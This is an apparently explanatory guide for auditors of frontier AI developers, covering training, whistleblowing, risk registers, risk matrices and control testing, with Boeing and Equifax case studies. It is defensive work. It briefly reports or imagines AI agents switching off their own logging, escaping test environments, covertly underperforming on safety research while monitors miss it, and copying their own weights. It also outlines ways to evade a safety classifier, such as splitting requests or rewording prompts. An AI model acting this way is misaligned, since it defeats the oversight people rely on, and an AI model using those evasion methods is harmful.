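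The guidance concerns crime, and the department warns prosecutors against using it as a checklist. But its questions suit AI safety well, since a release approver is a gatekeeper in this sense. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, the department still expects companies to have effective, risk-based compliance programmes under its 2026 enforcement policy.

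Boeing shows what can happen when a company measures only completion. After two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed, in 2018 and 2019, it expanded a safety management system across the company, and Congress ordered an expert review. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and conducted over 250 interviews. It published its findings in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, a report named after the part of the law that required it. (The FAA is the US aviation regulator.)

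Boeing required all employees to take training on the system in 2021, 2022 and 2023, and executives had to complete it to qualify for part of their long-term pay. The company counted how many employees finished but didn't measure competency. Yet many employees the panel interviewed showed no knowledge of the system's purpose or procedures. The panel didn't give a percentage, so its report doesn't establish how common the problem was, but it found similar results in surveys by two unions.

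The training was academic in the first year but used realistic scenarios by the third, an improvement the panel welcomed. The documents were a bigger obstacle. Boeing kept changing them, and described one revision of the main manual only as "Major Rewrite". It also wrote them to satisfy regulators, and the panel struggled to find guidance explaining what they meant for an ordinary employee's job. An auditor at an AI developer can check for the same problem by giving an engineer the safety framework and asking which sentences apply to their work.

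### Questions, drills and interviews

A scenario question tests whether someone can use what they learned. An auditor might ask a release approver to imagine that, two hours before a launch, an evaluator writes that one dangerous-capability test didn't let the model reason step by step, so the score may understate the model's capabilities. The auditor then asks what the approver would do and whom they would tell.

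The auditor should agree the acceptable answers with the framework's owners before anyone sits the test, or they may be tempted to accept whatever senior people say. Past mistakes make good questions. In 2024, for example, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic methods for drawing out a model's abilities, including the technique missing in this scenario. It judged the resulting risk to be low.

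All 40 people with authority over releases and safeguards should take the test. For the other 2,360 staff, a random sample is enough. If 60 people in a sample of 100 know what to do, the true figure for those staff is probably between 50% and 70%. That is precise enough to tell a board that far fewer staff know what to do than the 97% who completed the training.

People can give the right answer in a test and still freeze or defer to a manager under pressure, so the auditor also needs drills. In one drill, the on-call engineer would receive invented evidence that a safeguard has stopped working. The auditor would record how long the news takes to reach someone with authority to act, and where it was delayed. This could reveal problems that a quiz would miss, such as an engineer spending three hours looking for the right person.

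Results from different drills are hard to compare because some drills are easier than others. In the phishing study, the choice of email mattered far more than the training. A developer's staff might similarly appear to improve between spring and autumn because the autumn drill was easier. The auditor can reduce this problem by preparing two scenarios, giving each to a random half of the teams in spring, and swapping them in autumn. Teams will have to keep the details to themselves until the autumn drill.

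Interviews can reveal why people failed. Auditors should ask about actions rather than vocabulary, because some Boeing employees who couldn't explain the company's safety terms could still describe daily work that fitted those terms. An engineer who has never heard of a "key risk indicator" but stops work when a test score passes the limit is following the framework. It also helps to watch people look for the current framework and the form for reporting a breach. Another course won't fix the problem if half of them open an old version.

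### Whether staff report breaches

Training should also enable staff to report a breach. At Boeing, employees did not know which of several reporting channels to use or when, and they distrusted the anonymity of Speak Up, the company's preferred channel. Most took their concerns to a manager instead. That may have worked in many cases, but managers did not consistently enter the reports in the safety system, so the FAA panel could not verify that anyone had resolved the concerns.

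Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three main channels for employees' safety concerns: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a forum for suggesting improvements, and an anonymous channel for breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. An engineer who discovers that a colleague has switched off a classifier could plausibly use any of them. An auditor could describe five such situations to a sample of staff and ask where they would report each one. Differing answers matter less if the people who run the channels forward reports to each other, which the auditor can also test.

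In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic makes commitments about the anonymous channel that are specific enough to audit. Staff can choose who receives their report, and the choices include at least one executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company promises to investigate promptly, document each report and its findings, and update the board every quarter on all reports, substantiated or not. The auditor can compare the log of reports with the board's papers to see whether any are missing.

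In December 2025, AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, pointed out that an earlier version of Anthropic's detailed reporting policy covered only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy and left other misconduct to unpublished policies. In March 2026, Anthropic published an update that added reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. The informal route is valuable because an engineer who isn't sure what the Responsible Scaling Policy requires may be reluctant to file a formal accusation.

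The U.S. Department of Justice suggests testing a hotline by tracking a report from start to finish. An auditor could follow a real report through the records, or submit an invented one after telling only one director. The invented report should describe a faulty process without accusing a real person. The auditor would note when someone replied, who could read the report, whether anything in it revealed who sent it, and whether it appeared in the next update to the board.

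If a reporting channel received no reports all year, it may be that nobody broke the framework, or that nobody knew about the channel or trusted it. An anonymous survey can help show which. Suppose 30 people say they saw what they thought was a breach, but the channel received four reports. Several people may have seen the same event, and others may have told a manager. The auditor should find out how many told no one, and why.

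The EU's Code of Practice treats such surveys as evidence of a healthy risk culture, which signatories must promote. Its examples of good signs include staff who understand the framework, know and actively use the reporting channels, and feel comfortable raising concerns, as well as reports that lead to appropriate action. The auditor should look at response rates by team as well as the answers, because the people who trust the company least may not respond.

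Incentives are also part of risk culture. The FAA panel reported that product safety accounted for about 4% of Boeing's 2022 annual incentive award. An auditor can calculate the same percentage for a developer's executives and compare it with the share that depends on revenue or launch dates.

Stelling and colleagues scored risk culture as one of six parts of risk governance. The median company scored 20% on governance as a whole, but a company that adopted its peers' best commitment on every point would score 75%. This gap was wider than in any other area they assessed, so most developers could improve their frameworks a lot by copying their competitors. Even a company that scored 75%, however, might employ engineers who don't know how to report a breach.

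### Internal audit as a contact for whistleblowers

Schuett suggests that whistleblowers could go to internal audit. This would help most where the other recipients of complaints helped make the disputed decision. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, for instance, both approves releases and receives reports of breaches. The alternative recipient is an executive who may have supported the same release. An internal auditor has no part in the decision and can already obtain the relevant logs and minutes.

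Boeing had a similar conflict. Managers who decided on pay, promotion and discipline could also have to investigate safety reports from their own reporting chain, and some employees hesitated to report because they feared retaliation. Some of the staff who carry out safety checks on the FAA's behalf said that their managers treated them differently after they raised concerns, or that they received new assignments they hadn't asked for.

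If internal audit runs the reporting channel, it can't give independent assurance that the channel works, so someone else, such as an outside firm, would have to test it. Engineers may also see auditors as people looking for their mistakes, and avoid them. And another channel could add to the kind of confusion the panel found at Boeing.

A developer can avoid most of this by keeping its existing form and adding the chief audit executive to the list of recipients. The company's investigators would still handle most cases, and internal audit would take those that involve senior management. Internal audit could also check some months later what had happened to the pay, duties and promotion prospects of people who reported under their own names. There may be only three or four of them, so the auditors should leave out identifying details when they report their findings to the board.

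Staff should also know which outside authorities they can approach, because an internal channel that ends with the board is of little use to an engineer who believes the board is ignoring a danger. Prosecutors ask whether a company trains its employees on external whistleblower programmes and the laws against retaliation, and an auditor can include both in the scenario questions.

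## Testing the risk register for missing risks and misleading scores

If an engineer reports a safety concern that proves justified, the risk behind it should appear in the risk register. Outsiders can't check whether it does, because developers publish very little about their registers.

### What developers disclose

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on whether their safety frameworks describe an established system for tracking risks. OpenAI and NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta scored 50%, and the other seven scored 25% or less.

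OpenAI and NVIDIA received the same score for very different things. OpenAI described evaluations that show when a model has reached a capability threshold. These evaluations measure dangers the company already knows about, but they don't list risks with owners and planned actions. NVIDIA has something closer to a register, a repository of potential hazards "mapped to assets" so that product teams can look up the ones relevant to them.

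In *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (2025), Simkin, Pope and colleagues explain that NVIDIA built the repository from consultations, market data and public databases of AI incidents. They acknowledge that this approach suits models with known abilities and a known use. For frontier models, which NVIDIA wasn't developing at the time, they would add stress tests based on extreme but plausible scenarios. The document includes one sample entry but not the repository.

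An internal auditor can get the whole register. The auditor then has to check whether it omits serious risks and whether its scores rank the listed risks sensibly.

### Tracing evidence back to the register

The auditor can test the register against the same kinds of outside evidence used to plan the audit, looking for the entry that should cover each item.

| Evidence | Where to get the full list | Invented example of a gap |
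|---|---|---|
| Incidents and near misses | Incident tickets and on-call logs, not the risk team's summary of them | An AI agent switched off its own logging during a test, but every entry about logs concerns hardware faults |
| Evaluation results | All results, including those below a threshold | A model's hacking score doubled in six months, but nobody has revisited the cyberattack entry |
| Staff concerns | Whistleblowing reports, comments on draft risk reports, exit interviews | Three engineers worried about a contractor's access to the model weights, but the theft entry mentions only outsiders |
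| Public risk lists | Research databases, the EU's Code of Practice, other developers' frameworks | The register has no entry for harmful manipulation, and nobody recorded a reason for leaving it out |

The auditor should count a register entry as a match only if it covers the same kind of cause, event and consequence. In the logging example, a search for "logs" would find several entries, but the owner of an entry about disk failures has probably never considered an agent that hides what it did.

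The auditor's measure of coverage also depends on when entries were created. Suppose the auditor traces 50 items and finds matching entries for 42. If staff created 12 of those entries after the audit began, the register covered only 30 of the 50 items, or 60%, when the audit began.

Campos and colleagues recommend public lists such as the AI Risk Repository, a database of risks from the research literature. They would let a developer leave out a risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and would require the developer to document the reason. Nine of the twelve companies whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues studied scored 10% or less for justifying exclusions, and OpenAI had the highest score, 50%. An auditor will therefore often have to ask who decided to leave a risk out and whether the reason still holds for the latest model.

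### Risks that fall between owners

A risk can be missing from the register because two managers each think the other owns it. Suppose a developer gives AI agents broad permissions on its internal network. The head of security thinks the research teams control their own agents, while the research lead thinks permissions are a security matter. Neither records the risk, and each thinks their own part of the register is complete.

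To find such gaps, the auditor can give every manager the same list of risks and ask each of them separately to mark the ones they own. If nobody marks a risk, it has no owner. The auditor also needs to follow up on any risk that two managers mark, because each may be relying on the other to act.

A central risk team could catch many of these gaps, but Stelling and colleagues found no framework that set up a team to coordinate all of a company's AI risk management. NVIDIA scored highest on this measure, at 50%, for mentioning teams with the authority to intervene.

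Companies can also miss risks when they share responsibility for an operation. In April 2010, a blowout at the Macondo oil well in the Gulf of Mexico destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 people and injuring 17, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016). BP operated the well, Transocean owned the rig and Halliburton did the cementing. *Catastrophic Failures in Risk Management* (Leiss, 2011) quotes the presidential commission's finding that mistakes by all three companies were the immediate causes. *Oil Spill Commission cites avoidable 'management failure' as Macondo blowout cause* (University of Alaska Anchorage, 2011) reports that the commission also concluded that better management would have improved the ability of people at the companies to identify, evaluate and communicate risks.

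That conclusion concerns the companies' management in general, so it isn't evidence that a better risk register would have prevented the blowout. But it does give an auditor a reason to question people outside the developer. If a cloud provider hosts the model weights, the auditor should ask the provider which of the developer's risks it thinks it is managing, and compare the answer with the developer's register.

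### Models that only staff can use

Developers use new models internally before they release them. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had advanced hacking abilities, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public announcement, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. If a developer reviews its register quarterly, staff could therefore start using a model like this just after one review, and the developer could release it before the next.

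California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice all cover risks from internal use. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend that a developer write a risk report, with an argument for why the model is safe to use, whenever it gives staff a substantially more capable or riskier model. Their definition of internal use also includes released models that staff can run with extra capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters. A register organised by public product names could easily miss these versions.

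The auditor should get a list of every model and version on the company's servers, with the date staff first had access to each, and compare the list with the register. The auditor also needs to know what staff use each model for. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) singles out "privileged tasks", which shape the developer's own research or infrastructure, such as generating training data, evaluating models and maintaining core systems. If an unreleased model helps test its successor, a fault in the first model could hide a danger in the second. An entry about employees misusing the model would not cover that risk.

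### Risks nobody has named

Incident records and public lists contain only risks that someone has already noticed. To find others, Campos and colleagues recommend open-ended red teaming, in which people look for dangerous behaviour without keeping to a fixed list of categories. Their example of such a discovery involves long context, a model's ability to take in a lot of text at once. Developers had worried about models learning dangerous biology in training, but a model with a long context could also learn it from documents a user supplied. A register entry that relied on removing dangerous material from the training data would not cover this pathway.

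According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers look for emerging risks by studying how people use their released models or by consulting experts from fields outside their current risk categories. An auditor can check what the developer did with the findings. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta the highest marks for adding new risks to its assessments, but objected that Meta's process starts only when a model can enable someone to carry out a whole threat scenario, so a model that helps with four steps out of five might never trigger it.

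Comparing two independent lists gives a rough estimate of how many risks are still missing. Suppose outside specialists list 30 serious risks without seeing the register, the register contains 40, and 20 risks appear on both lists. The specialists found half of the register's risks (20 out of 40). If they are equally good at finding all risks, their 30 are also half of the total, which must be about 60:

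estimated total = 30 × 40 / 20 = 60

The two lists together contain 50 different risks, so about ten are on neither. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate of ten is probably too low, because the specialists and the risk team will have read many of the same papers and so tend to miss the same risks.

### Britain's pandemic risk assessment

A register can have an entry with the right title and still miss the scenario that matters. The British government had long planned for an influenza pandemic before 2020, but the chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

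The government's risk assessments included new infectious diseases other than influenza. But officials modelled these on SARS and expected no more than about 200 deaths in the UK, according to The Herald's *How well prepared was the UK to cope with a pandemic?* Covid-19 killed more than 200,000. The Inquiry called using SARS as a template a significant error, because it suggested that a disease other than influenza wouldn't spread easily enough to cause a pandemic.

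The Inquiry held that officials could and should have foreseen the missing scenario at the time. City AM's *Covid-19 Inquiry* reports that the Inquiry rejected the idea that the pandemic was a "black swan" and blamed the health department and the Civil Contingencies Secretariat for leaving the scenario out. A summary by NHS Providers (2024) lists five major flaws in the government's approach. The first was too much reliance on a single influenza scenario, and another was the failure to consider how one risk could set off others.

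Changing one assumption at a time in each entry is a better test than comparing headings. An auditor who only compared headings would have found entries for both influenza and other new diseases, and might have passed the assessment as complete. For the disease modelled on SARS, the auditor would ask what happens if it spreads as easily as influenza. For the theft of model weights by outsiders, the auditor might ask what happens if the thief is an employee, or if the model copies its own weights. A changed scenario that is plausible and much worse needs its own entry or a recorded reason for leaving it out.

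The Inquiry also found that risk assessments from 2008 to 2019 repeatedly referred to contingency plans for an outbreak like SARS. The government could not produce any evidence of these plans, and the Inquiry was not satisfied that they had ever existed. An auditor can catch a similar problem by asking for a copy of every document that the register cites.

### A sample register, read by an auditor

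The illustrative register from Gomez and colleagues is good practice material, although they don't claim that it is complete.

| Risk | Rating | Trend | Last assessed | What an auditor might ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders use a model's hacking abilities for a catastrophic cyberattack | 15 | Rising | Q4 2025 | What has changed, and why hasn't the owner raised the rating? |
| A state steals the model weights | 15 | Steady | Q3 2025 | Has anyone reassessed this since the latest model? |
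| Employees misuse an unreleased model | 8 | Steady | No date | Which models does this cover? |
| An evaluation fails to detect a dangerous capability | 10 | Rising | No date | Which other ratings depend on the evaluation? |
| A model helps someone develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 15 | Rising | No date | How can anyone know that the risk is rising? |

The three undated entries all have a trend arrow. Establishing a trend takes at least two assessments of the risk, so the auditor should ask to see them. If fewer than two exist, the trend is unsupported.

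The entries also depend on each other. If an evaluation fails to detect a model's hacking or weapons abilities, the ratings for cyberattacks and weapons may be too low. The board could easily miss this connection, because the evaluation failure has a lower rating than the dangers it would hide.

One kind of catastrophic risk is missing altogether, because the register has no entry for a model that acts harmfully on its own.

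Finally, three risks share the highest rating, 15. If the register uses the common scale of 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, a board member who sees only their product can't tell whether a 15 means a likelihood of 5 and an impact of 3, or the reverse.

### Why multiplied ratings mislead

Suppose a developer's register contains these two risks:

| | Likelihood | Impact | Score | Expected loss |
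|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 5 (a 50% chance) | 3 ($10 million) | 15 | $5 million |
| Risk B | 3 (a 5% chance) | 5 ($10 billion) | 15 | $500 million |

The scores are equal, but the expected loss (the probability times the size of the loss) is a hundred times higher for risk B.

The score is misleading because the numbers from 1 to 5 are ranks. A rank shows which category is higher, but not by how much. In this example, going from 3 to 5 multiplies the probability by ten on the likelihood scale, but multiplies the loss by a thousand on the impact scale.

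Multiplying ranks can put risks in the wrong order even when the scales are consistent. If each step on both scales means a tenfold increase, a risk with likelihood 5 and impact 1 has ten times the expected loss of one with likelihood 3 and impact 2, but the first scores 5 and the second scores 6. Adding the ranks would put these two risks in the right order (6 against 5), because the ranks are logarithmic and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities.

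Changes in a score are just as hard to interpret. In the invented weight-theft entry, the controls reduce the likelihood rating from 4 to 2 and the score from 20 to 10. Theft has become a hundred times less likely if each step on the likelihood scale is a tenfold increase, or four times less likely if each step is a doubling. In both cases, a director who concludes that the controls have halved the risk underestimates the reduction.

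Risk matrices are tables that sort risks by likelihood and impact. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Cox calculated that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Matrices can also be "worse than useless" if more severe hazards tend to be rarer.

A risk matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose a matrix scores frequency and severity from 0 to 1 and counts anything above 0.5 as high. A hazard that is high on only one scale gets a "medium" rating, and a hazard that is high on neither gets a "low" rating. Now suppose that frequency and severity always add up to 0.75. A hazard with 0.375 on both scales has a risk of 0.375 × 0.375 = 0.14 and a low rating. A hazard with a severity of 0.7 and a frequency of 0.05 has a risk of 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 but a medium rating. A manager who dealt with medium risks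 first would start with the smaller risk.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested this criticism on Canadian data about 12 infections people can catch from blood transfusions. The more severe infections were indeed much rarer. The matrix put infections whose calculated risks differed a thousandfold into the same "low" category, but it didn't rank any of the real infections in the wrong order. A smaller risk got a higher rating than a larger one only after the researchers added artificial data points based on the pattern in the real data. Matrices can therefore rank risks in the wrong order, but this may be less common in practice than the theory suggests.

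Frontier AI developers have particular reason to worry about large differences within a category, because their worst risks have no obvious upper limit. The Frontier Model Forum notes that any event with more than 1,000 deaths counts as catastrophic in Britain's National Risk Register. If a developer used the same cut-off for an impact rating of 5, an accident that killed 2,000 people and a pandemic that killed 20 million would both be rated 5.

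### Checking the scores

The simplest way to check a register's scores is to recalculate them. NVIDIA's method multiplies frequency, rated from 1 to 4, by severity and by "observability". Severity and observability are each the sum of two ratings of 0.5, 1 or 2, so scores range from 1 to 64. In Simkin and colleagues' sample entry, three controls reduce the score for disinformation from 49 to 5. But no combination of the permitted ratings gives 49, and the nearest possible score is 48. Although the mistake is harmless in a template, in a real register it would suggest that someone had entered a number without using the method.

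An auditor can also work backwards from a score to find the assumptions behind it. If the sample entry started at 48, the three controls could reduce it to 5 only if blocking toxic prompts moved the frequency from the highest category to the lowest. The auditor would need strong evidence that the control works that well.

Auditors can also remove the ratings from ten entries and ask several qualified people to rate the entries independently. Ratings from risk matrices tend to vary a lot between raters, according to international guidance quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues. If three people score the same risk at 6, 12 and 20, the score in the register depends mostly on who filled it in.

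The auditor should also look at scores near any cut-off. On a five-by-five grid, the highest possible score below 12 is 10. If the board sees only risks that score 12 or more, and the register contains fourteen 10s and one 12, managers may be choosing ratings that keep risks off the board's agenda. The edit history can show whether a rating fell just before a board meeting.

### The case for keeping the matrix

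Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, offers a reasonable defense of matrices despite these faults, arguing that they make a workshop's results easy to present and direct attention to the highest priorities. The discussion can also be more useful than the rating it produces. For example, a security engineer and a biologist who disagree about whether a risk is a 2 or a 4 may discover that they have different attackers in mind.

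Vatanpour and colleagues also advise keeping matrices, but using them to inform decisions rather than determine them. A matrix is reasonable for a first sort of 200 risks, most of which are clearly minor, but much less so for deciding whether to release a model, when a tenfold error in one risk could change the decision. A developer could use a matrix to pick out the 20 most serious risks and then analyse those properly. It should also analyse every risk with the highest impact rating, however unlikely it seems, in case the first sort was wrong.

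### Probability ranges, scenarios and tolerances

The most direct improvement is to replace ranks with probability ranges, such as "between 1% and 5% a year". Events can show that a range was wrong, and two people who use the same range mean the same thing. A range also shows how unsure the risk owner is, which a single score does not.

A scenario model goes further by dividing a risk into steps and estimating each one. For the invented theft of model weights, it might look like this:

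| Step | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| A state-backed group makes a serious attempt this year | 50–90% |
| The attempt succeeds, if the group makes one | 5–20% |
| The group uses the model to cause serious harm, if it succeeds | 30–80% |

Multiplying the low estimates gives 0.75% a year, and multiplying the high ones gives about 14%. This range is probably too wide, since the true values are unlikely to be all at the low end or all at the high end. Better evidence would help most with the estimate for whether an attempt succeeds, which varies by a factor of four, more than either of the others. The developer should therefore probably pay for a realistic attack test before it commissions more research on what thieves might do with the model.

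Researchers have begun to build such models for AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that breaks a scenario into steps, estimates each step without AI, and then uses test results to estimate how much AI changes it. Other researchers have applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

The result still needs a limit to compare it with. Campos and colleagues prefer a risk tolerance that states a probability and an amount of harm, such as a maximum chance per year of a given economic loss. If the harm is hard to quantify, they would accept a maximum probability for a described scenario. Stelling and colleagues found no company with a fully numerical tolerance. Even for the scenario version, nine of the twelve companies scored 0% and the other three scored 10%. With a tolerance of 1% a year, the board could see that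 the weight-theft estimate of 0.75% to 14% lies mostly above the limit.

These methods work best when something similar has happened before. There is plenty of data on cyberattacks, but no record of an AI system escaping human control and causing a catastrophe. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers' risk estimates are mostly qualitative, and that the numbers they do have often come from experts rather than historical data. Ziosi and colleagues warn that scores can create a false sense of precision, and note that researchers have barely explored how far to rely on experts' estimates of frontier AI risks. A single risk may also involve many interacting scenarios, so a detailed model of one scenario can leave out most of the risk.

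An auditor can't tell whether an expert's 2% estimate of the chance of loss of control is correct, but can examine how the developer got it. The experts should have given their estimates separately before discussing them, and at least some experts should have no stake in the release. The auditor can also ask them to predict things that will soon be known, such as the next model's score on a hacking test, and record how often they are right. Good short-term predictions don't prove that someone can estimate the chance of a catastrophe, but repeated bad ones are a reason to give that person's estimate less weight. If the experts' estimates run from 0.01% to 10%, the register should include the whole range and the reasons for the disagreement, because a single middle figure would hide that some experts think the risk is a thousand times greater than others do.

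## Testing whether the controls in the register work

Every estimate of residual risk, whether a score of 10 or a range from 1% to 5%, depends on how well the controls work, so the auditor has to test them too.

### Testing one entry

In a hypothetical register entry, outsiders use a developer's released model to attack a power company's network. The risk owner has lowered the likelihood rating from 4 to 2 because of one control, a classifier that blocks requests for help with hacking.

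The auditor first checks that the classifier is in place wherever customers can use the model. An engineer can quickly demonstrate it in the company's own app, but customers may also reach the model through a programming interface or a cloud company that resells it, and one of those routes might have no classifier. The auditor can list the routes from billing records and send a few prohibited requests through each.

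The model on those routes should also be the one the developer evaluated. Gomez and colleagues, who provide sample control tests for each stage of a model's life, suggest checking this with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from the file of model weights. Changing even one number in the file produces a different hash. The auditor compares the hash of the copy the evaluators used with the hash of the copy on the servers that customers use. If the hashes match, the weights are the same.

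Models with identical weights can behave differently, because behaviour also depends on a model's instructions, its tools and how long it can reason before answering. The auditor should compare those settings separately. The hashes may differ for a legitimate reason, such as the developer compressing the model to make it cheaper to run. The risk owner would then need evidence that the evaluation results still hold for the compressed version.

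The auditor also considers whether the classifier would reduce this risk. An attacker could divide a break-in into small requests that each look like ordinary programming, and a classifier that reads one message at a time might allow them all. Past attacks are a good test of this. When red teamers get past a classifier, engineers may block only the exact prompts in the red team's report. Gomez and colleagues want auditors to read the unredacted report and verify that the fix addresses the root cause. An auditor can check this by having someone reword every prompt that originally succeeded. If the classifier now blocks all 20 of the original prompts but only 8 of the 20 reworded ones, the weakness is still there.

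A high success rate can also give less protection than it seems to. If the classifier blocks 99% of prohibited requests and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 different wordings has a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99^100). Suspending an account after three blocked requests would reduce that chance to about 3%, provided the attacker can't easily open another account.

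A demonstration on the day of the audit can't show whether the classifier ran all year, so the auditor reconstructs its history from the change logs. Suppose engineers switched it off for nine days in March because it was slowing the service down. If those days followed a launch and usage was three times the normal level, about 7% of the year's requests went unchecked, even though the classifier ran on 98% of days.

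Sometimes the records an auditor needs no longer exist. In a sample audit finding from Gomez and colleagues, a company had deleted key incident data under its normal retention rules before anyone investigated. An auditor with only 90 days of logs can give an opinion on only those 90 days, so the chief audit executive should ask for longer retention before the year begins.

If the register already contains a test result for the classifier, the auditor should find out who ran the test. If the engineers who built the classifier also ran the test, the auditor can rerun a random sample of the test cases to check the reported results, then ask an outsider to try new attacks to see whether the test was hard enough.

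Finally, the auditor asks the risk owner how they would know if the classifier had stopped working. The owner can't rely on complaints, because customers report harmless requests that were blocked, but attackers don't report harmful ones that got through. A week with few blocked requests could mean that there were few attackers or that the classifier was broken. To tell which, the owner could send the classifier 50 known prohibited requests every day and set an alarm to go off if it blocks fewer than 48.

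Gomez and colleagues also recommend investigating attacks that the developer detected and blocked. If the last of four controls stopped an attack, the other three had already failed, and their owners may not know it.

Auditors can test controls that aren't software in a similar way:

| Control in the register | Test from Gomez and colleagues | What could still be wrong after a pass |
|---|---|---|
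| The safety framework can stop a release | Find documented cases where it halted or materially changed a decision | It might not stop a release with more money at stake |
| Directors consider safety concerns before a release | Look for releases that went ahead despite a documented, unresolved concern | Staff may not have written their concerns down |
| A filter removes dangerous material from the training data | Trace a worrying output back to its source, and confirm that the filter caught known kinds of harmful content | The filter may miss kinds of content that nobody thought of |
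| Evaluations detect dangerous capabilities | Confirm that evaluators tried rigorously to draw out the model's abilities | The model may have abilities that no test covers |
| The company learns from incidents | Check that incidents led to suitable changes in models, controls or policies | The next incident may be of a different kind |

### What Equifax had on paper

Controls failed even at leading AI developers in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments, and OpenAI reported that its monitors had mostly missed a model covertly underperforming on safety research. The 2017 breach at the American credit agency Equifax is more useful for studying registers, because a regulator later published details of what the company had recorded and what it had done.

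Hackers obtained the personal data of about 148 million people in the US and 13.8 million in the UK. The British data was on American servers because a subsidiary, Equifax Ltd, had sent it to its parent company for processing. In 2023, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined the subsidiary £11.2 million.

Two years before the breach, the parent's internal auditors had found serious problems with patching, the installation of updates that fix known security flaws. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2023), the 2015 audit identified more than 1,000 known vulnerabilities on internet-facing systems and more than 7,500 on internal ones. About three-quarters of the external vulnerabilities and 93% of the internal ones were over 90 days old. The auditors warned that the company had not adequately designed its patching controls.

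On 8 March 2017, a US government cybersecurity team published a warning about a flaw in Apache Struts, software that Equifax used. A patch was already available. Equifax emailed the warning to its system administrators the next day, but the mailing list was out of date, so some of the people responsible for installing the patch never received it. A manager who did receive it didn't recognise that the flaw affected software their team looked after. Equifax also had a scanner for such flaws, but it searched only the top-level folders and missed this one. Hackers began their attack on 13 May, and nobody noticed until 29 July.

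According to the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018), which summarises an investigation by the committee's Republican staff, Equifax failed to see the data leaving because a digital certificate had expired 19 months earlier. The company had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains. The committee blamed unclear lines of authority for an "execution gap" between the company's IT policies and its operations.

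Equifax had a procedure for circulating warnings, a scanner and a monitoring system, so an auditor who asked only whether these controls existed would have passed them all. Simple tests could have exposed the faults in each, without anyone having to foresee the Apache Struts flaw. An auditor could have sent a trial warning and asked every administrator to confirm receipt, planted a harmless copy of a known flaw in a subfolder to see whether the scanner found it, and listed the expiry date of every certificate.

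In 2015, the British subsidiary's own risk register listed controls for managing suppliers, including annual visits to a supplier's data centre and security meetings every two weeks. A later version listed site audits. But the subsidiary didn't treat its parent as a supplier and never audited it, even though their contract allowed audits. Senior staff told the FCA that even raising the idea would have been inappropriate. One person responsible for data protection resigned over the parent's attitude to being audited.

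A security executive who worked for the subsidiary but reported to the parent owned the supplier risk. The executive relied on the parent's certificates for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, without seeing the audit reports behind them. The FCA's notice is unclear about how much the executive knew of the 2015 patching audit. One passage implies that the executive would have learned of it only by asking for the parent's audits, but another states that the executive knew of concerns such as those the audit identified.

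On 7 June 2017, the executive told the subsidiary's board that patching had "materially reduced" the vulnerability of its computers. By then, the hackers had been active for more than three weeks. The FCA found no evidence that the directors asked how long the patching was taking or what risk remained to the British data on the parent's servers.

One control in the register operated as planned but still failed the subsidiary. For data breaches, the subsidiary relied on the parent's central incident response team, which investigated the attack but told only the people it thought needed to know. The subsidiary learned of the attack about five minutes before the public did. By then, the parent had known for six weeks, according to the FCA's *Financial watchdog fines Equifax Ltd £11 million*. From the subsidiary's point of view, the team's procedures had a design fault, which an auditor could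 have found by reading the procedures and asking when a British director would be called.

### Signs of a misleading entry

The register at Equifax's British subsidiary had several faults that an auditor could look for at an AI developer.

| Misleading entry | Sign that reveals it |
|---|---|
| A plan listed as a control | The description contains words like "develop" or "roll out", and nobody can show the control running |
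| An action closed on the owner's word | The only evidence of completion is a message from the owner |
| An owner without budget or authority | Someone else decides whether the owner's requests for money, staff or changes go ahead |
| A rating lowered with no new evidence | The edit history has no test, new control or change in the threat near the date of the reduction |
| A risk "accepted" by someone not entitled to accept it | The person who signed is more junior than the risk policy requires |
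| One control counted against many risks | Sorting the register by control brings up the same one again and again |
| A test that predates the current model | The test date is earlier than the model's release date |

The subsidiary's 2016 entry on hacking listed a plan as a control. The British security team was still developing risk assessments and security plans, which it intended to complete for high-risk applications first. AI developers could easily make the same mistake. Stelling and colleagues found that companies tend to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them in advance. If someone copies such a promise into the controls field, the residual rating will reflect protection that doesn't exist yet. The auditor should ask the owner to move the promise to the planned actions and rate the risk again without it.

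Equifax also shows how an action can look complete when it isn't. In 2016, the subsidiary stopped sending data to its parent for an identity-checking product and believed that the parent had deleted the old records. The two companies' staff had exchanged emails about the deletion, and an employee had checked the table that used to hold the data and found it empty. But other copies remained on the parent's servers and accounted for all but about 15,000 of the British victims. If an AI developer's researchers report that they have deleted an old set of model weights, the auditor should have someone search all the company's storage for copies.

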